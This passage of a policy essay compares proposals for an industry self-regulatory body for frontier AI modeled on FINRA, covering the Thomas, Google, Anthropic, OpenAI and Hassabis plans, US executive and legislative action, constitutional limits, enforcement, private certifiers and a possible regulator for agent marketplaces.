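FINRA has also been slow to use its power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", which warns investors. It labeled no firm in the first year it could, though SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, according to Fortune (2026). SLCG has an interest in finding fault because it advises law firms that bring securities cases, and a new procedure may take a while to produce results. But SLCG used only public information, which FINRA also had.

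### The proposals

Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, published the first detailed plan for a self-regulatory body for AI in April 2026. He argued mainly that competition tempts companies to test less, because a company that spends longer testing a model releases it later and loses customers. If every company must run the same tests, none loses business by running them. But a common rule can also be weak, as in the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, where brokers benefit from a self-regulatory organization because it lets them all keep investigations rare.

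Thomas wanted Congress to give legal powers to the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary safety group that most leading AI companies already belong to. Each company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, for instance, its developer would have to run more tests before releasing it. If the developer skipped them, the Forum could suspend the model, fine the company or, in extreme cases, put it out of business.

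In June, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for federal regulation. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a body modeled on FINRA, called a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO). The other two companies preferred government agencies. Anthropic (2026) proposed an agency that could seek fines and possibly stop a company from releasing models. Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would evaluate the strongest models before release but could not block them.

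On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body that could also coordinate a slowdown in AI development if the dangers grew. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. The Bloomberg report, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), says the regulator's funding and tests were undecided. Thomas published a revised plan at the end of the month.

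| Proposal | Who must take part | Who pays | Who runs it | Penalties | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, July version | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations | Companies that supply computing power, through a levy | Elected industry governors and a slightly larger number of independents | Extra tests or monitoring from the SRO, large fines and suspensions from its supervisor | A government agency, then the courts |
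| Google | Developers of frontier models | Industry | Independent directors and industry representatives | Not specified | A government agency |
| Hassabis | Nobody at first, later anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | Mostly industry | A board including independent technical experts and open-source representatives | No US release for models that fail, once testing is compulsory | The federal government, in a way not specified |
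| Bessent's plan | Not public | Undecided | Not public | Not public | Probably the SEC |
| Anthropic | Developers above set levels of computing and of revenue or research spending | Developers or a shared fund for outside evaluators | A government agency | Fines that rise with worldwide revenue, and possibly bans on releases | The courts |
| OpenAI | Developers of the most capable models | Congress for CAISI, developers for their auditors | CAISI | Unspecified, but no power to block a release | Developers can release a model against CAISI's advice |

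The proposals set very different thresholds for which developers they cover. Anthropic's plan would cover a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Google and Thomas start with a threshold ten times higher, which Thomas says only a handful of models exceed. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* would use benchmark scores instead, so a developer that built a dangerous model cheaply would still have to take part. All these thresholds depend on what a company has built, so a marketplace that lists 100,000 agents but trains no models falls below every one of them.

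### What Washington has done

In early June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The order is voluntary and gives officials no power to approve or block a model, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Yet within weeks the government used export controls to make Anthropic disable its best models, and it pressed OpenAI to make significant changes before a release. ARI, an advocacy group, called the result a "de facto" licensing scheme. Companies that fear more interventions like these have a good reason to prefer a self-regulatory body with written rules, even if they would rather have no regulator.

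The administration then drafted an executive order calling for an SRO for companies that make state-of-the-art models. By 27 August the draft had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hess (2026) reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* that the White House was also considering a ban on Chinese open models. That month, an official said the administration had finalised its framework for sharing models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

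An executive order could not create a body like FINRA because, Thomas argues, only Congress can make membership compulsory and the rules binding. He suggests that the president could meanwhile sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which can protect such agreements from antitrust suits. The government could then buy AI only from companies that follow the resulting standards. Developers that want government contracts would have a reason to comply, but others could ignore the standards.

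A bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July. The bill would rely on licensed private auditors instead of a self-regulatory organization. As of August, the Senate Commerce Committee was planning to consider its own legislation on frontier AI.

### Control by the largest companies

An AI SRO might have only a dozen members, so a few companies could dominate it more easily than any broker could dominate FINRA. Thomas answers that the companies are rivals, and that some of them will always want a particular rule enforced against the others. This is plausible for rules that cost some companies more than others. If a test costs one company $10 million and its rival $100 million, the first has a reason to support it. Neither has a reason to support a test that costs them both $100 million and mainly protects third parties. Weak enforcement suited all of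 Nasdaq's dealers, even though they were rivals too.

Independent board members are the usual remedy. Thomas originally proposed giving every company a seat, but dropped the idea because it would make the board too big. With 12 companies, a board with two more independent members than industry members would need 26 members. In the July version, developers elect a smaller number of industry governors.

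But Thomas would also require each new independent governor to win the support of a majority of the industry governors, because he wants people the industry respects. If the board had five industry governors, three could reject any candidate with a reputation for being strict. The supervising agency could veto a candidate it thought too lenient, but it could not install a stricter one.

A majority of outsiders can also become less independent over time. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, report concerns that the interests of FINRA's public governors may shift towards those of the industry. On a board of 12 public and 10 industry governors, the industry would gain a majority if two public governors sided with it.

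Funding creates a similar problem. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded evaluation to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. Thomas's levy on computing would make the SRO less dependent on developers for money. If the SRO hired 200 engineers at $1 million a year each, his benchmark for their pay, it would need $200 million a year for salaries. Split equally among 12 developers, that would be about $17 million each. If American customers spent $400 billion a year on computing, a 0.05% levy would raise the same total from thousands of them. The levy would not completely separate the SRO's funding from developers, because Google and some other large suppliers of computing also develop frontier models.

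Nguyen and colleagues would go further and bar AI companies from funding decisions about what counts as safe. Companies would pay only for shared testing equipment, and research institutions would evaluate the models. This is a better safeguard than relying on the board alone, but it would need money from a neutral source, which they do not name.

Under these proposals, companies would also commit funding and model access together, for several years at a time. Evaluators currently get access at each company's discretion, one release at a time. An evaluator who published an unwelcome finding could therefore lose access to the next model, even if a neutral fund paid his salary.

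### Constitutional limits

Under US constitutional law, Congress cannot give government power to a private body unless a government agency keeps control of it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court applied this limit to FINRA, temporarily barring it from expelling the brokerage firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. FINRA could once expel a broker without waiting for the SEC's review, but the broker can now stay in business until that review is finished. If courts treated an AI SRO the same way, a company might be able to keep a disputed model on the market until the supervising agency had ruled.

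The Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes an AI version of FINRA, raises a broader challenge. In a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, it argues that FINRA violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which governs how people who exercise federal power get their jobs (WLF (2026)). If the courts agreed, the president or another official would probably have to appoint the leaders of an AI SRO.

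Thomas tries to meet the first concern by having the supervising agency approve every rule, hear appeals and enforce the rules itself when necessary. The second concern is harder for him to meet because he wants only the SRO's private board to be able to remove its members, which is the kind of arrangement the foundation attacks. He sees the board as the best protection against political interference, since the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Giving the government more control would make the SRO easier to defend in court, but it would also leave the SRO more exposed to changes of president.

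The Anthropic and OpenAI plans mostly avoid this problem because a government agency would make the important decisions. Thomas objects that an ordinary agency could not hire enough experts, since Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million a year. OpenAI proposes special hiring rules for CAISI that would allow competitive pay, though perhaps not $1 million.

### Thin enforcement

Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the proposals for an AI SRO, and his revision moves the heaviest penalties to the supervising agency. The SRO would mostly inspect companies, negotiate improvements and impose lighter penalties such as extra testing. It would be only a little stronger than the nuclear institute was at Peach Bottom. Suppose a company could earn $300 million by releasing a model a month before finishing the required tests. An order to do more testing afterwards would not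 deter it, so deterrence would depend on whether the agency was willing to impose a much larger fine.

Hassabis's plan would eventually impose a strong penalty by barring models that failed its tests from release in the United States. But it sets no penalty for a company that hides a bad result. Testing would also start as voluntary and become compulsory only after it had proved reliable, so a company that expected to fail would have a reason to argue that the tests were not yet reliable.

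The audits in Google's plan are weaker than they first appear. Until there are agreed national standards, each company would write its own safety framework and hire an auditor to check that it had followed it. The auditor's report would go confidentially to the FARO, but the company could fix problems before the auditor finished it, so the FARO might not learn how long a serious fault had existed. Walker's (2026) summary of the plan, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, even calls the audits voluntary.

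Anthropic's plan has the most detailed penalties. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. To keep companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the plan suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign good ones to companies at random, and that the industry pay them through a common fund. This closely resembles the system that made pollution audits more honest in Gujarat, although Anthropic presents random assignment and shared funding as options, not requirements. The evaluator would publish its review, so outsiders could see whether it disagreed with the company.

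### Whether an SRO could replace public rules

In an article for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, Steele (2026) argues that self-regulatory organizations (SROs) can play a narrow role in regulating AI but cannot replace public oversight. The history of American finance supports this. According to the Cato Institute (2026), Congress gave the SEC much more power over SROs in 1975 because self-regulation had left gaps. The SEC could then change SROs' rules, write its own and enforce the law directly.

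Supporters of an AI SRO can reply that they want this kind of supervision from the start. In Thomas's July plan, the government could tell the SRO to write a rule on a given subject by a deadline and impose its own rule if the response was inadequate. Without this threat, he says, the SRO's best strategy would be to write only the minimum the law required. He and Steele therefore agree more than the term "self-regulation" suggests.

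They may still disagree about how much to leave to the SRO. Thomas would limit it to catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, so other laws would have to deal with everything else. It therefore matters whether Congress overrides state laws when it creates the SRO. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws that address the same frontier risks. Anthropic would accept this only if the federal rules were at least as strong as its own proposals, and it would keep people's right to sue under state law. A state law that helps someone sue over an agent's fraud would probably survive under either plan.

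An SRO also has to keep up with its industry better than a government agency would, or there is little reason to have one. Supporters expect it to, because it can pay staff more and change minor rules immediately. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that nobody yet has a settled way to measure how dangerous a frontier model is. Fast rule changes are less valuable if they are based on unreliable tests, whether an SRO or an agency makes them.

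### Certifiers that companies choose

Some lawmakers prefer to license several private bodies, usually called independent verification organizations, and let them compete to certify AI developers. Supporters expect competition to produce better and more up-to-date standards than a government agency or a single self-regulatory organization would.

California's SB 813 would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed in the 2026 session. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme in spring 2026 that lets the state approve up to five certifiers. Certification there will help a company defend itself in court but won't fully protect it. The federal FRONTIER Act would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed auditors, who would report to the government. Virginia is studying the idea.

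LawAI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers under these schemes. A developer that disliked one certifier's findings could hire another, and in Connecticut it could have up to four others to choose from.

The reply, made in VentureBeat, is that the government would regulate the certifiers and revoke the licences of lenient ones. Whether that works depends on how often the government catches them. Suppose a certifier can keep a client worth $1 million by overlooking a problem, and its licence is worth $5 million. The threat of losing the licence deters it only if the chance of getting caught is more than 20%. The government would have to repeat some of the certifier's tests to catch that many violations.

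Thomas makes the related criticism that the government must duplicate private auditors' work, by developing and running its own tests, to know whether their results are valid. But duplicating a random fifth of that work, as in Gujarat, would be much cheaper than duplicating all of it.

LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated a risk. Thomas doubts that insurance can handle catastrophes. Private insurers together provide only $500 million of cover for a nuclear plant, less than the $750 million to $2 billion that covers a single commercial aircraft. Insurance is more promising for agent platforms. Thefts by AI agents would probably be frequent and fairly small, so insurers could learn from claims which platforms were risky and charge them more. But insurers pay only if the platform is liable, which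 is still uncertain for a marketplace that merely lists an agent.

### Who would be left out

None of these proposals appears to impose obligations on a marketplace or tool registry for distributing other people's agents. Google leaves AI below the frontier to existing law, and Hassabis exempts non-frontier models. The draft executive order concerned companies that produce state-of-the-art models, and the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement applies to the largest frontier developers. Connecticut's scheme gives certified companies an advantage in court but does not seem to require certification.

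API resellers are a partial exception. Under Thomas's July plan, Congress could bar cloud companies, API resellers and businesses that deploy AI from offering a foreign model unless the SRO had certified the American version. For open-weight foreign models, the government would keep a list of approved ones, and anyone deploying one would have to declare that they had not weakened its safeguards. These rules would require a reseller to check which model it sold, but not whether its customers were criminals. A reseller of an approved American model would have no new duty.

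Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would be covered as developers, although they also sell access to the models that power other people's agents. Thomas wants inspectors to look at how developers monitor their models after release, which could reveal whether a company watches for customers trying to make biological weapons. These inspections would probably not cover the studio that used Claude to run fake dating profiles, because ordinary fraud is not a catastrophic risk. Tech Policy Press makes the broader criticism of Google's plan that the company is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

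FINRA itself comes closer to regulating agents. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, FINRA expects brokers to supervise the AI agents they use, limit what those agents can do and keep good logs, although it had not yet changed its formal rules. If a broker's agent cheats a customer, FINRA can punish the broker. This works because the broker is a known company that needs its registration. An anonymous operator on an agent marketplace has nothing comparable to lose, so a self-regulatory body would have to hold the marketplace responsible.

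### What an SRO for agent platforms would need

FINRA can make brokers obey its rules because they cannot trade without being members. Agent platforms have no such requirement, so a registry that disliked the rules of a self-regulatory body could decline to join. Congress could make membership compulsory, but it would struggle to enforce this against a free registry run from abroad. Companies that platforms depend on could add pressure. Card networks could refuse to process payments for marketplaces that had not joined, and the makers of agent software could have their agents warn users about tools from unapproved registries and reject those tools unless the user decided otherwise.

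Most of the platforms could not fund the body either. A 1% levy on AgentMarketIndex's estimate of a month of agent sales would raise only about $750, enough for roughly 19 hours of review at $40 an hour. A levy on the models and computing that agents use, similar to the one Thomas proposes, would raise far more. If model providers sold $20 billion of access a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $20 million. This levy would also let small registries join without paying fees they could not afford. Thomas's argument that compliance costs are trivial for companies that spend billions on training does not apply to these registries.

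A board made up of platforms and their customers would leave out many of the people whom agents harm, such as the targets of phishing emails. Banks that repay fraud victims could represent some of these people, since banks lose money when a scam succeeds and see many cases. Consumer groups and the owners of websites that agents attack could hold other seats. Platforms should probably hold a minority of the seats, and they should not be able to block the appointment of other members.

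The SRO's most useful service might be a shared record of banned operators, similar to FINRA's public record of advisers. A marketplace that bans someone now protects only its own users. If an operator moves through ten marketplaces and each spends $20 on a review before banning him, they spend $200 in total and he has a chance to cheat people on all ten. With verified identities and a shared record, one review might be enough.

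A shared record would make mistakes more harmful, because a developer wrongly banned by one marketplace could lose access to all of them. The self-regulatory body would therefore need to give developers a quick appeal, ideally before it shared the ban, with a faster procedure for obvious malware. Members could also use the record to exclude competitors, so an independent panel should decide disputed cases. Congress would need to pass a limited antitrust exemption so that rival platforms could legally share the information.

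Penalties should not depend on victims complaining, since many will never know which platform was involved. The SRO's inspectors could plant harmless test agents that break the rules and fine a platform for each one it misses. If they plant 100 and the platform catches 60, a fine of $5,000 per miss comes to $200,000. A detector that catches 80 would save the platform $100,000, so it would have a reason to keep improving. The SRO would have to set smaller fines for a small registry, or could instead require the registry to hide new tools until an outside scanner had checked them.

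The SRO might still plant easy tests to make its members look good. A government supervisor would need to run some of its own tests and compare the results with the SRO's. It would also need the power to punish a platform when the SRO did not. Thomas rejects the Federal Trade Commission for evaluating biological risks, but it might suit this job better because it already handles consumer fraud. CAISI would be a better choice for the technical tests, but it has little experience punishing companies.
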